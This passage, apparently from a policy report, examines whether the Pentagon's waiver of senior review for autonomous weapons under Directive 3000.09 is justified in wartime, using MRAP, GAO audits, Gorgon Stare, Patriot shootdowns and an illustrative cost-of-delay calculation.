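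| Date | Event | MRAPs produced by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2005 | Marine commanders make an urgent request for armored vehicles | 0 |
| November 2006 | The Marine Corps awards the first contract | 0 |
| March 2007 | Testing of the competing designs begins | 29 |
| October 2007 | The first units are ready to operate with the vehicles | 1,278 |
| June 2008 | Developmental and operational testing ends | 9,946 |
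| July 2009 | The military has 13,848 vehicles in the two war zones | 16,204 |

The Navy's acquisition chief told the program to move as fast as possible without skipping any mandatory step. The military normally finishes testing a vehicle before giving it to troops, but this program tested, built and fielded its vehicles at the same time. The Marine Corps, which bought the vehicles for all the services, ordered thousands before operational testing began and thousands more before it ended.

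The buyers limited the risk in other ways. They kept requirements to a minimum, used only proven technology and started with four test vehicles from each of nine manufacturers. One manufacturer couldn't deliver its test vehicles on time, and another's didn't meet the minimum requirements. The Marine Corps then bought 110 vehicles from two companies whose designs turned out to have too many problems to field. That was less than 1 percent of the 14,173 vehicles on order in 2008, a small loss compared with the months saved.

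But those months were a fairly small part of the whole delay. About 33 months passed between the commanders' request and the first operational units, including 21 before anyone signed a contract. The Marine Corps first answered the request with armored Humvees, the military's standard light truck, and commanders spent the next 18 months asking for something stronger. Testing can't have caused the delay in those 21 months, because the program had nothing to test yet. Deciding to buy MRAPs earlier would have saved more time than any shortcut in testing them.

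#### What the tests found

Testers outside the program made the most serious discovery. The program office planned to test the vehicles only against explosive charges of the size named in their minimum requirements, but enemy bombs in the war zones were already bigger. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) insisted on larger explosions that matched those in combat.

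Those tests revealed significant weaknesses and showed that some MRAP models protected their crews far better than others as the bombs got bigger. According to DOT&E's *FY 2016 Annual Report* (2016), the office immediately reported this to Pentagon leaders and field commanders, despite resistance from the Army. The program then designed fixes for vehicles already in the war zones and those still on the production line. DOT&E believes the changes likely saved lives. The office was defending its own record, but it is hard to dispute that a vehicle could pass every test in the original plan and still be vulnerable to bombs the enemy was known to use.

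The updated loitering munition could have the same problem. If the requirement describes last year's jammers and the Army tests only against the requirement, a perfect score would be little evidence that the munition works against this year's jammers.

Other tests found problems with reliability, handling and safety in every manufacturer's vehicles. Army evaluators still rated all the models effective, with limitations that included their weight, poor mobility and areas around the vehicle that its gun couldn't cover. Sullivan said most of the more than 300 soldiers surveyed in the field were satisfied. They liked the vehicles for convoys and route clearance but found them poorly suited to narrow streets and off-road driving.

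Poor off-road mobility mattered more as the war in Afghanistan grew. One model, the Navistar Dash, finished operational testing in December 2009. DOT&E's *MRAP Family of Vehicles* reported that it couldn't cross open country and averaged 121 miles between serious failures, against a requirement of 600. The manufacturer's new suspension raised the average to 1,259 miles in DOT&E's results for the following year. The rush had produced a bad vehicle, but testers identified the fault and engineers corrected it in about a year and a half.

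The emergency also created long-term costs. The Pentagon had expected to need only a few vehicles for a short time, so it paid the manufacturers to maintain them. By 2008 it expected the vehicles to last 15 years, and the Army was preparing to support more than 10,000 of them from five companies, each with its own parts and procedures. The program eventually grew to 27,000 vehicles and $45 billion, according to Diplomatic Courier's *Morbid Math Unwrapping the Value of the MRAP*.

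#### How many lives the vehicles saved

Estimates of how much MRAPs protected troops differ widely. Breaking Defense (2012) reported the Pentagon's claim that troops in MRAPs were 14 times more likely to survive an explosion than troops in Humvees. That could be literally true only if no more than one in 14 people in the Humvees survived, so officials probably meant that troops in MRAPs were 14 times less likely to die. Diplomatic Courier reports a smaller difference, with casualty rates (deaths and injuries together) of 6 percent in MRAPs and 22 percent in armored Humvees. Neither comparison accounts for where commanders sent each vehicle or how large the bombs were.

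The MRAP program office itself estimated that the vehicles saved 40,000 lives, a figure Tadjdeh reported in *The MRAP* along with doubts about the program's cost. About 7,000 American troops died in the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. If the estimate were right, several times as many would have died without MRAPs, so the number is hard to take seriously.

The economists Rohlfs and Sullivan (2011) found a much smaller effect in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations*. (Ryan Sullivan is not the GAO director.) They compared monthly deaths over 71 months in about a fifth of the Army's battalions in one war zone as the Army replaced their vehicles. They adjusted for differences between units, provinces and months, since a battalion in a violent province would probably lose more soldiers whatever vehicles it used.

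Economists found that replacing light trucks with medium-armored ones reduced deaths in infantry units at a cost of $1.1 million to $24.6 million per life saved. Replacing the medium-armored trucks with heavily armored ones, at about $600,000 each, did not appreciably reduce deaths further. Security rules kept the economists from naming the vehicles in their paper, but in a later *Foreign Affairs* article they made the same argument about MRAPs and factory-armored Humvees.

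The economists acknowledge that their study is limited because the heaviest trucks arrived during a relatively safe period, when even a much better vehicle had fewer deaths to prevent. They found suggestive evidence that the trucks would have been worth the money in heavier fighting. The study also left out benefits such as successful missions and attacks the enemy never attempted.

The Pentagon's claim and the economists' finding may both be true, because the claim is about individual explosions and the finding is about all deaths in a unit. A truck can protect its crew well in a blast but do little to reduce the unit's total deaths if the enemy builds bigger bombs, as insurgents did when the military armored its Humvees, or if the unit changes how it travels. Rohlfs and Sullivan found that armored and cavalry units that received better trucks used them in place of even heavier vehicles,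 such as tracked ones, and suffered more deaths as a result.

Tests might likewise show that the updated munition hits far more tanks per launch than the original, but it would help the campaign less if the enemy responded with cheap decoys.

Part of the uncertainty was avoidable. DOT&E's *FY 2010 Annual Report* (2010) says that after DOT&E reported on the MRAP in March 2010, the Secretary of Defense ordered officials to give testers better access to the combat casualty data they needed to judge how the vehicles performed in the war. By then, the military had been using MRAPs for more than two years.

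### Where the time went in other urgent programs

A waiver gets a weapon fielded sooner only if the review is delaying it. GAO studied delays in urgent programs between 2010 and 2012 and found that most of the delay had other causes.

#### The 2010 case studies

GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2010) examined 23 urgent requests from the field. All but one of the resulting systems reached troops within two years of a theater command's endorsement. Finding the money was the main cause of delay in 11 of the 23 cases. One request for communications equipment in Afghanistan took 474 days, and officials spent 131 of them deciding which service would pay.

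The Pentagon already had rapid acquisition authority for urgent needs but had used it only four times since fiscal year 2005. Officials told GAO that the services showed little interest in asking for it. The authority did little to speed up acquisition because no single office was responsible for deciding when to use it.

Immature technology also caused delays. After troops in Afghanistan asked for a vehicle-mounted detector for buried bombs, the first ones took 435 days to arrive because engineers still had to develop the experimental system. Waiving a later approval could not have shortened that work.

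In the most worrying case, Angel Fire, an airborne system for countering homemade bombs, stayed in the field for more than 18 months without meeting the troops' needs. The joint process had no formal way for commanders to tell the officials in charge how well new equipment performed. The Army tracked its own equipment, but joint leaders couldn't tell from its reports whether a system had met the original joint request.

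#### The 2012 schedules

GAO's *Urgent Warfighter Needs* (2012) covered 45 projects that responded to 25 joint requests. Auditors could trace the schedules of 30 projects from the Joint Staff's validation of the request to actual or expected fielding, and 26 of those met or were expected to meet the two-year goal. Nineteen ran later than planned, 12 of them by at least three months. Officials attributed the delays to funding, contracting and testing.

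For the 21 projects that had already reached troops, GAO broke down the median times by the kind of equipment.

| Kind of equipment | Projects | Months from validation to contract | Months from contract to first fielding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off-the-shelf | 8 | 9.5 | 4 |
| Modified off-the-shelf | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| New technology | 4 | 2 | 9 |

Finished products took the longest overall, even though the military could have them soon after signing a contract. Officials needed many months to choose a product, find the money and get the contract signed. One project to supply handheld fingerprint and identity scanners went through five contracting officers before it had a contract. The projects that modified equipment or developed new technology all built on work already under way.

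The pattern reversed after the contract, when projects that needed new or modified technology ran into technical problems and testing delays. The updated munition would belong with these projects because it puts new software on an existing airframe. The new-technology row covers only four projects, though, and three of them responded to the same request for wide-area surveillance, so the exact numbers mean little.

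Some of the testing was clearly worth the wait. In response to a request for a handheld detector that could find nonmetallic bombs underground, the military tested two candidates side by side. Both failed at first, including the one it had originally chosen, and engineers fixed the other one sooner. The tests contributed to a 10-month delay before the project got its funding, but without them the military would have sent soldiers out with a detector that missed bombs.

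Officials also found ways to save time without dropping any checks. The median wait for funding fell from eight months for requests validated in 2008 to one month for those validated in 2010. Pentagon officials partly credited a group of senior leaders who met every three weeks to deal with urgent requests. A tow truck for disabled MRAPs reached troops within six months of validation, partly because a manufacturer had guessed the military would want one and had already developed it.

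#### Was review the obstacle?

These audits suggest that someone with an urgent need should look first at money, contracts and unfinished engineering. They can't show how long the senior review takes, because GAO published both before the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. GAO also warned that the 2012 results applied only to the projects in its sample, which included every joint request above $100 million in the period but only some of the smaller ones.

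The number of offices handling urgent needs may have been a bigger problem than excessive scrutiny. In 2011, GAO counted at least 31 organizations that managed these needs or helped meet them faster.

Someone judging a waiver request should ask for the program's whole schedule, including when the money and the contract will be ready.

### Gorgon Stare

Gorgon Stare was a set of cameras that the Air Force mounted on Reaper drones to watch a wide area at once. Existing drones sent back a single video feed of a much smaller area. The Air Force developed the system quickly to meet a combatant command's request, and in late 2010 the 53rd Wing at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida began testing it.

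The first seven test flights, totaling 64 hours, produced imagery that the testers called unusable, and they paused testing in November so the problems could be addressed, FlightGlobal reported. Their draft report, dated December 30, found that the cameras had trouble following people by day and vehicles by night. Even when the system found a target, it couldn't determine the exact location, which troops would need to fire at it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Proposed drone spy system fails testing, according to draft report* (2011).

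The draft report listed 13 shortfalls and recommended against fielding the system until the Air Force had fixed seven serious ones. The system's pictures were often worse than those from drones already in Afghanistan. The public learned this only because the defense analyst Winslow Wheeler obtained the report, according to Nextgov's *Internal Air Force report* (2011).

The Air Force replied that the leaked document was a draft. Its spokesman, Johnson (2011), said a revised memo in January listed three issues, all with fixes in place. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *All Eyes on Gorgon Stare* reported that he also said the Air Force wouldn't field the system until the theater commander accepted it. In a separate FlightGlobal report, Lieutenant General David Deptula, who had overseen Air Force intelligence and surveillance until the previous August, blamed the test process and human error rather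 than the system. The Air Force sent Gorgon Stare to Afghanistan later in 2011.

The public accounts make it hard to tell whether the testers were too strict or the Air Force too eager. Engineers may have fixed most of the problems in a few weeks, but the January memo may also have used a lower standard. Someone auditing the decision would want both versions of the memo and the test data behind each change.

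Letting the theater commander make the final decision was reasonable in one respect, since the commander knew what the troops lacked and could compare the new pictures with the old ones. But the commander had also asked for the system. Having the requester decide is tolerable for a camera, because analysts can see that a picture is blurred and stop relying on it. An inaccurate location is more dangerous, because it can look as convincing as an accurate one to someone about to order a strike.

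### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft: a British Tornado on March 23, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on April 2, killing the pilot. Between those two incidents, the pilot of a US F-16 fired a missile at a Patriot radar that appeared to be targeting his plane.

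Patriot had been in service since the 1980s, and no official waived a senior review to send it to Iraq. It would probably be exempt from that review today as a supervised defense against missile attacks. The shootdowns still show that testing and training can miss problems when they don't resemble the war that follows.

#### What the investigators found

In January 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance. It judged the system a success against its main targets, ballistic missiles. Patriot engaged nine of them, with eight confirmed kills and one probable. But the board also described three problems that had contributed to the deaths of friendly aircrew.

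- **Identification:** The electronic system that tells friendly aircraft from enemy ones performed poorly. Training exercises had shown this many times, and the board was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a lasting fix.
- **Shared information:** Patriot units and the other parts of the air defense network did not reliably share what they knew about the aircraft overhead, so a crew might have little beyond its own radar to go on.
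- **Automation:** The procedures for using Patriot were largely automatic, and the Army trained operators to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack, when people have no time to consider each target. In Iraq, the enemy fired few missiles and the sky was full of friendly aircraft.

A British military inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that Patriot had classified the plane as an enemy radar-homing missile. The crew thought it was under attack and had very little time to decide. The crew's training had focused on general threats rather than those it was likely to meet in Iraq, and had done little to teach it to recognize false alarms.

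A human operator supervised the system but didn't prevent the deaths. An operator with a few seconds, little outside information and training to trust the computer will usually agree with it. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training. The fielding checklist in the 2023 directive covers much of the same material.

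#### Why a short test could miss the problem

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, so two shootdowns amount to about one per 20,500 flights. If every flight carried the same risk, which is a simplification, a test with 1,000 friendly flights would have only about a 5 percent chance of producing even one shootdown, and the testers would most likely report none.

The risk was very uneven. Many flights never came near a Patriot unit, while an aircraft with faulty identification equipment flying toward one was in much greater danger. Testers don't need 20,000 flights if they deliberately recreate that dangerous combination, but they have to think of it first. Similarly, the Army would learn less about the updated munition's danger to civilians from a thousand searches over empty desert than from a few dozen over roads with tractors, buses and armored ambulances.

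Exercises had already exposed the Patriot's identification problem, but nobody with enough authority insisted on a repair. The two senior approvals are supposed to give someone that authority before a weapon reaches the field.

### Attack drones in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon has recently been quick to field one-way attack drones, which fly to a target and explode. In December 2025, a few months after Hegseth ordered the department to buy and field inexpensive drones faster, US Central Command announced that it had deployed a squadron of one-way attack drones in the Middle East. These drones, called LUCAS, cost about $35,000 each. Central Command reported using one-way attack drones in combat for the first time when the United States attacked Iran at the end of February 2026.

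Central Command described the LUCAS drones as designed to "operate autonomously", but that doesn't establish that they select their own targets. A drone may steer itself to coordinates an operator has chosen, in which case it would need neither the senior review nor a waiver.

Central Command hasn't publicly described LUCAS as choosing what to attack. The deployment is good evidence that the Pentagon can now get a new munition into combat within months, but it provides very little information about how well such munitions behave when software chooses the targets.

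### Speed, defects and control over force

The MRAP program is the best argument for moving quickly, and most of its speed came from doing things in parallel. A sponsor could copy much of that approach without a waiver by building the munitions and training soldiers during the senior review. The sponsor would risk wasting some money, as the Marine Corps did on 110 trucks, if the officials refused.

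The record on defects is also fairly reassuring, at least where independent testers stayed involved. Between 2009 and 2016, DOT&E sent Congress more than 20 early reports on equipment the military wanted to use before full testing was complete. According to the office, the services either fixed the problems in those reports before deployment or told commanders about them. Engineers could repair a truck's hull or suspension after the truck reached the war zone, and the soldiers inside usually knew when something had broken. But as Angel Fire showed, this works only if someone passes the complaint on.

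Among these cases, only Patriot provides direct evidence about mistakes in choosing whom to attack. Its errors were rare, but they killed people before anyone could correct them. Investigators could reconstruct what had happened because the victims were friendly aircrew and the Patriot units survived. The updated munition, however, destroys itself when it strikes, probably in enemy territory and after its link has failed, so its operator might never learn whether it hit a tank or a civilian vehicle.

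The Army would therefore learn much less about the munition's targeting from wartime use than the military learned about trucks. If the Army planned to fill gaps in testing with combat experience, it would need another way to observe each strike. A surveillance drone overhead might work, unless the jamming that cut off the munition also cut off the drone.

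## Whether the exception defeats the check in wartime

The waiver clause in the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 exists for emergencies, and a critic can object that an emergency is the worst time to skip the senior review. The argument has three steps:

1. War makes commanders want new weapons sooner, so they ask for more waivers and the Deputy Secretary has more reason to grant them.
2. War also makes hidden faults likelier, because engineers hurry, troops take weapons to places nobody designed them for, and the enemy works hard to fool them.
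3. The Pentagon therefore skips the review for the weapons in which reviewers would have found the most.

If this is right, senior officials would mostly review weapons that were not urgently needed, while the weapons most likely to attack the wrong people would be used in war without that review.

The argument fails if either premise is false. Even if war raised the demand for waivers, each waiver would risk little if new weapons were as reliable as before. If war made weapons less reliable, the review would still catch faults as long as the Deputy Secretary refused nearly every request.

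### Human Rights Watch's criticism

In 2023, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published a critique of the reissued directive. They counted the waiver among the "significant loopholes" the department had kept from the 2012 text, because it lets high-level officials set aside the senior review in cases such as urgent military need. They urged the United States to limit the use of waivers and make the reviews transparent, but did not ask it to delete the clause.

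Some critics of the waiver object more broadly that the directive doesn't ban any autonomous weapon. They want the United States to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those that operate without meaningful human control. The directive lets the department field a weapon that targets people after a senior review, which the Deputy Secretary can waive. A weapon that targets soldiers on foot is therefore eligible for the same waiver as one that targets tanks, although it is usually harder for software to tell a soldier from a civilian than to recognize a tank.

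The critique quotes a passage from the directive's glossary that supports the idea that war makes faults more likely, though the critique does not argue this itself. The passage lists possible causes of failure, including jamming, spoofing (feeding a system false signals), decoys, cyberattacks and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". Most of these are far more common in war than in peacetime.

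### Whether war brings more waivers

The Pentagon expects future wars to increase its need for autonomous weapons. In April 2026 it revised its doctrine on joint targeting, the official procedures by which US forces decide what to fire at, without announcing the change. The document is unclassified but not public. Bloomberg reviewed a copy and reported on it in June, in a story carried by NDTV. According to a new chapter on the future of targeting, the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The chapter describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which AI initiates them and a human monitors.

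The same doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas", and leaves commanders responsible for following the law of war. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them. The claim about completely autonomous systems is a forecast, so it doesn't authorize fielding one.

Someone could still cite the doctrine in a waiver request as evidence that the need is real, but it is a poor reason to skip review once a war has started. The doctrine gives the department a good reason to build autonomous weapons before a war, and if the department expected in April 2026 to need them, it could start developing and reviewing them then.

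There is little sign so far that war produces a rush of waivers. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had been required to undergo the senior review. The outlet wrote that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had the features that trigger the review or that every weapon that did had received a waiver. Gregory Allen of CSIS suggested in 2022 that the review was so demanding that no organization had tried it. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons.

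The United States was fighting in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria for much of that time, so war alone does not seem to have created much demand for weapons that need the review. But the enemies in those wars mostly couldn't jam American drones on a large scale. A war against China would be different. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, argues that autonomous weapons are "increasingly critical" as the US military prepares to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. He was making the case for building such weapons, and he doesn't mention waivers.

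#### The Deputy Secretary as gatekeeper

A defender of the clause can reply that only the Deputy Secretary, the department's second-ranking official, can grant a waiver. A colonel whose troops are under fire can't approve one, and neither can the company that makes the weapon. The Deputy Secretary also has to answer for the whole department, including the damage if a weapon that skipped senior review kills civilians.

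Requiring the Deputy Secretary to approve each waiver probably limits how many are granted. It does less to ensure that they go to the right weapons, because the Deputy Secretary may hear a detailed account of the emergency and very little about the software. The three reviewing officials and their working group would normally provide information about the software, but a waiver lets the requester skip their review.

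The Deputy Secretary also works in a department under orders to move quickly. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. Vincent reports that the officials setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command plan to send the president their choice of commander by January 7, 2027, and that the command's approved mission is to "rapidly build" affordable uncrewed systems. These pressures exist without a major war, and the 2023 clause doesn't require an ongoing operation. A larger share of waivers may therefore come outside wartime than the objection assumes.

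### Whether war makes faults likelier

War can change a weapon's software, missions, surroundings, targets and likely countermeasures within a month, and the 2023 text can require a new review after any of these changes. A related duty is to watch for changes that call for more testing. Scharre connects this duty to the "brittleness" of AI and autonomous systems. A brittle system works well in familiar conditions but can fail abruptly in unfamiliar ones.

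Software updates help but also create new risks. Wood and Hamilton explain in *Winning by the Rules*, a September 2026 article on weapons reviews, that troops have good reason to want models retrained on current data from the war. But even a small change to the data or the training process can shift a model's behavior significantly, in ways that are hard to understand. Testing one version can also take longer than building the next.

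On July 6, 2026, Russian operators launched about six small drones toward a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, 14 kilometers from the front. The drones had no radio link, and the operators had not designated a target. One drone's software selected a target, most likely propane tanks of a kind it had been trained to recognize, according to a New York Times investigation summarized in Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. The drone missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and killed three civilians.

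The updated loitering munition in the earlier examples would work similarly once jamming cut its link. But the Zaporizhzhia strike is imperfect evidence for the objection. The drone may have chosen the target its makers intended and then steered badly, which could also happen with a semi-autonomous weapon. Russia's military doesn't follow Directive 3000.09, and nobody can say whether a review like the Pentagon's would have found the fault. The case shows that jamming gives armies a strong reason to remove the operator, and that the resulting mistakes can happen near homes.

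Some urgent weapons are much less worrying. As a rule of thumb, Horowitz finds it easier to imagine autonomous weapons working well when the battlefield is "cleaner". He expects algorithms to handle enemy ships and planes more easily than individual people, and he considers an autonomous tank among the hardest to create and test. A waiver for a missile that recognizes warships in an empty stretch of ocean might therefore add little risk, even in a desperate war. The loitering munition is the kind of weapon the objection describes, because it has new software, the enemy is adapting to it, and the roads are full of civilian vehicles.

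### The duties that survive a waiver

Most of the directive's duties to design, test and legally review a weapon remain in force after a waiver. Horowitz describes the senior review as a simple checklist based on existing rules, and he argues that any weapon should be able to meet its requirements. The Congressional Research Service likewise calls it a secondary review, in addition to the standard one. A defender of the waiver clause could conclude that a waiver removes only a second check of work that someone has to do anyway.

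If the checklist for senior review requires only evidence that a program already has, presenting it shouldn't take long, and the case for a waiver is weaker. Horowitz concludes that the requirements don't place an undue burden on the services. A program that can't complete the checklist quickly may lack the evidence, and in that case the senior review is worth doing.

The reply also depends on having enough people to carry out the remaining duties. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation by two-thirds. That office pushed for the larger test explosions that exposed weaknesses in the MRAP. Congress may not accept the cut, but if it does, there may be too few independent testers to replace the senior review.

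Even the requirement for human judgment may be losing support. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warns that the department's January 2026 AI memo "apparently removed" the requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of judgment over the use of force. That seems to overstate the change in the rules, because the requirement is in the 2023 directive and Bloomberg still described it as current policy in June. But a program manager could take the memo's emphasis on speed as a sign of senior leaders' priorities.

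### A rule with no exception

Allen's 2022 essay doesn't discuss waivers, and Breaking Defense's 2023 report quotes Horowitz and Scharre on the review but not on waiving it. So the best argument for keeping an exception has to be based on how officials would probably behave without one.

If the directive had no waiver clause and soldiers were dying for lack of the updated munition, the Army might field it anyway and call the deployment an experiment. It might stretch an exemption to cover the munition, such as the one for semi-autonomous weapons, which don't need a senior official's signature. Or the Secretary might rewrite the directive for all weapons just to get this one fielded. A waiver is better than any of these because it forces someone to acknowledge that the weapon needs a review and that one named official decided to go without it.

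This is a good reply to anyone who wants no exception at all, but it doesn't justify the present clause, whose only test for a waiver is an undefined "urgent military need". Nor does it answer Human Rights Watch, which asked only for limits on waivers. An exception can become the easiest way around a rule. If waivers were as easy to get as exemptions, officials would have less reason to misuse exemptions, but the review would catch no more faults than before.

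### The cost of delay, with invented numbers

The most serious reply to the objection is that people may die while a review delays a weapon's use. In his counter-drone memo, Hegseth instructs officials to treat delay as an operational risk, though The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reports that the memo doesn't authorize compromises to public or service members' safety. The strength of this reply depends on how many lives would be lost to delay and how many the review would save.

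All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the updated munition would save 0.2 lives a day, or one life every five days, and the Deputy Secretary has three options:

- **A 60-day review** finds and fixes every serious fault but delays the weapon by 60 days. The delay costs 60 × 0.2 = 12 lives.
- **A waiver** causes no delay. If there is a 10 percent chance of a fault that kills 40 people, the expected cost is 0.10 × 40 = 4 lives.
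- **A 10-day review** catches three-quarters of such faults. The delay costs 10 × 0.2 = 2 lives, and the faults that it misses cost a quarter of 4, or 1 life, for a total of 3.

On these numbers, a waiver is much better than the slow review and slightly worse than the fast one. But the objection is about what happens when war changes the numbers, so the table shows the expected deaths if the chance of a fault rises to 40 percent, the weapon becomes four times as valuable, or both.

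| Situation | Lives saved per day | Chance of fault | 60-day review | Waiver | 10-day review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0.2 | 10% | 12 | 4 | **3** |
| Only the fault risk rises | 0.2 | 40% | 12 | 16 | **6** |
| Only the urgency rises | 0.8 | 10% | 48 | **4** | 9 |
| Both rise | 0.8 | 40% | 48 | 16 | **12** |

The waiver drops from second best to worst when only the fault risk rises, as a critic would predict, and becomes the best option by a wide margin when only the urgency rises, as a commander would predict. When both rise fourfold, the losses from every option also rise fourfold, so the ranking does not change.

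Even if war makes weapons both more urgent and more dangerous, a waiver still beats a 60-day review when the two effects are about equally strong. To favor the slow review, the critic has to show that the risk of a fault grows faster than the value of having the weapon early. If *v* is the number of lives saved per day and *p* is the chance of a fault, the slow review loses 60*v* lives and the waiver loses an expected 40*p*, so the slow review is better only when *p* is more than 1.5 times *v*. At 0.2 lives a day, the chance of a fault would have to exceed 30 percent.

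The expected loss from the fast review is 10*v* + 10*p* lives, so it is better than a waiver whenever *p* is more than a third of *v*. When *v* is 0.2 lives a day, the fast review is better at any fault risk above about 7 percent. A commander would need to show that the weapon was extremely valuable or already very reliable before skipping even a 10-day review made sense.

The fast review doesn't have to be very good either. At the starting point, it does as well as a waiver if it catches half of the faults. At a 40 percent fault risk, it only has to catch one in eight. Even a hasty review is therefore more worthwhile when the weapon is more likely to be faulty.

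These results also assume that the review causes all of the delay. If the factory needed 50 days anyway, the 60-day review would lead to only 2 deaths at the starting point. That is fewer than the waiver, which would still lead to 4, but more than the 10-day review, which would cause no delay and lead to 1.

### Whether a fast review is possible

Critics and defenders of the waiver might disagree about whether ten days is realistic for a senior review, even if they agreed on everything else. The directive sets no deadline for the review, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published how long one takes.

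People who know the directive well describe it very differently. Allen called the 2012 version an "incredibly rigorous" process in which senior officials had to certify 11 additional requirements, each with considerable evidence. Horowitz's "simple checklist" sounds like something a prepared program could finish in a week or two. The 2023 reissue may explain part of the difference. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the reissue made clear to project managers what they would have to satisfy.

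Testing the updated munition's software against jammers, decoys and civilian traffic is harder to speed up than reading a file, and a deadline for signatures doesn't shorten those trials. Wood and Hamilton accept that reducing bureaucracy is necessary but argue that it can't solve this problem for machine learning. They consider the time pressure sharper for the senior review than for the legal review or for testing. If the senior review starts only when the weapon is ready to deploy, any fault reviewers find may force engineers to rework every later version built on the faulty one.

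Wood and Hamilton propose starting earlier, with the military placing legal and operational advisers inside defense firms to give advice during development if the company wanted it. By the time senior officials received the file, much of the evidence would exist and the obvious problems would be gone. Wood and Hamilton admit that this would not fully solve the problem. The advice would be voluntary, and an adviser who had spent a year helping to design a weapon might be slow to see its flaws, so officials would still need to check the result. But it would make a 10-day review much more plausible for a weapon whose makers had prepared for it.

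Ukraine has shown that a country at war can test weapons against specific requirements. In September 2026, its defense ministry tested drones that lock on to a target and finish the attack themselves, Hindustan Times reports. Each drone had to detect a moving, lightly armored vehicle from at least 500 meters away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. The ministry says a human decides to use the technology, so the test examined whether a drone could hit its intended target. The reviewers of the updated munition would also need to know whether it avoids attacking tractors and ambulances, which takes many more trials.

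A realistic fast review would probably limit the munition to settings that ten days of tests could cover, such as open desert. The munition would then save fewer than the full 0.2 lives a day, but the limit could remove much of the risk.

### What the numbers leave out

The example counts deaths from one weapon and treats every life equally. It omits at least three things that could change the answer.

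#### Escalation

The example assumes a fault kills at most 40 people, but a munition that attacked a neutral country's convoy could bring that country into the war. KJZZ reports that AI researchers have long worried that weapons with little human control could quickly escalate wars. Suppose one fault in a hundred widened the war and killed 10,000 people. At the starting point, this would add 0.10 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 10 expected deaths to the waiver, for a total of 14. The 60-day review would be slightly better than the waiver, with 12 expected deaths, and the 10-day review would still be the best, with 5.5.

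Delay can also lead to escalation. An army that loses a city for lack of munitions might use more destructive weapons to retake it. Nobody can estimate either risk precisely, and the answer may depend more on these guesses than on everything in the table.

#### Precedent

A Deputy Secretary who has granted a waiver for one munition will find it harder to refuse a similar request from another service. Program offices that come to expect waivers may stop preparing for review. Fast reviews depend on evidence collected in advance, so they would become harder, and the next waiver would look more necessary.

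Horowitz also considers the directive a strong signal to other countries and a model for their own policies. Frequent waivers would weaken that signal. He adds that the review can build trust among the troops who have to use these weapons. Soldiers who don't trust a waived munition may not use it, and then it wouldn't save 0.2 lives a day.

#### Who bears the harm

In the example, delay kills American soldiers. A fault might also kill American soldiers, or it might kill civilians in the country where they are fighting, as it did in Zaporizhzhia. Commanders will press the soldiers' case with the Deputy Secretary, but nobody will speak for the civilians unless a lawyer or a reviewer raises the risk to them. The senior review is where the directive requires officials to consider that risk.

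The law of war doesn't let a commander decide only by comparing the total number of lives lost, though counting every life equally is a reasonable start. It forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and it requires feasible precautions to avoid such harm. If the front could hold for the ten days needed to test whether the munition mistakes buses for tanks, a commander would struggle to explain why the test wasn't feasible.

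## Recording, reporting and auditing a waiver

The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress in writing about every waiver of the senior review. For earlier years, the public evidence is mostly a few remarks by officials, none of which shows whether a Deputy Secretary has ever granted a waiver.

### What officials have said

The Pentagon's clearest remark on whether it has granted waivers is its 2019 statement to Breaking Defense that it had not yet "required" any weapon to go through the senior review. A weapon with a waiver isn't required to go through the review, so the statement would be true whether or not the Pentagon had granted any waivers.

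It seems more likely that every weapon that fired by itself was exempt, or that the ones that weren't exempt were still in the laboratory. In 2023, Breaking Defense noted that even the most advanced programs, including the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft and the Navy's uncrewed ship Sea Hunter, were still experimental.

The Congressional Research Service also wrote in 2019 that no weapon was known to have gone through the review, according to a footnote in Human Rights Watch's critique. It explained that the United States was not known to be developing lethal autonomous weapons. A classified program could have received a waiver without the public knowing, so this doesn't settle the matter either.

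In January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons with campaigners but said the department was "constantly having conversations about weapon systems" to see whether they should be reviewed. This suggests that officials were deciding which weapons needed review under the directive. The statement included no figures for approvals, refusals or waivers, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a clearer one since.

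Anyone who asks again should request the number of weapons approved, refused and granted a waiver at each of the two stages. The number of weapons that program offices had declared exempt would also help, because Human Rights Watch wanted to know who decides whether a weapon needs review, and a count of waivers alone wouldn't answer that.

### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

Three laws now require reports about the directive or the weapons it covers. The reports all go to the defense committees (the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers of Congress). The first two rows follow the Congressional Research Service's summary, and the last follows the enacted text.

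| Law | Subject | Deadline | Contents | Classification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
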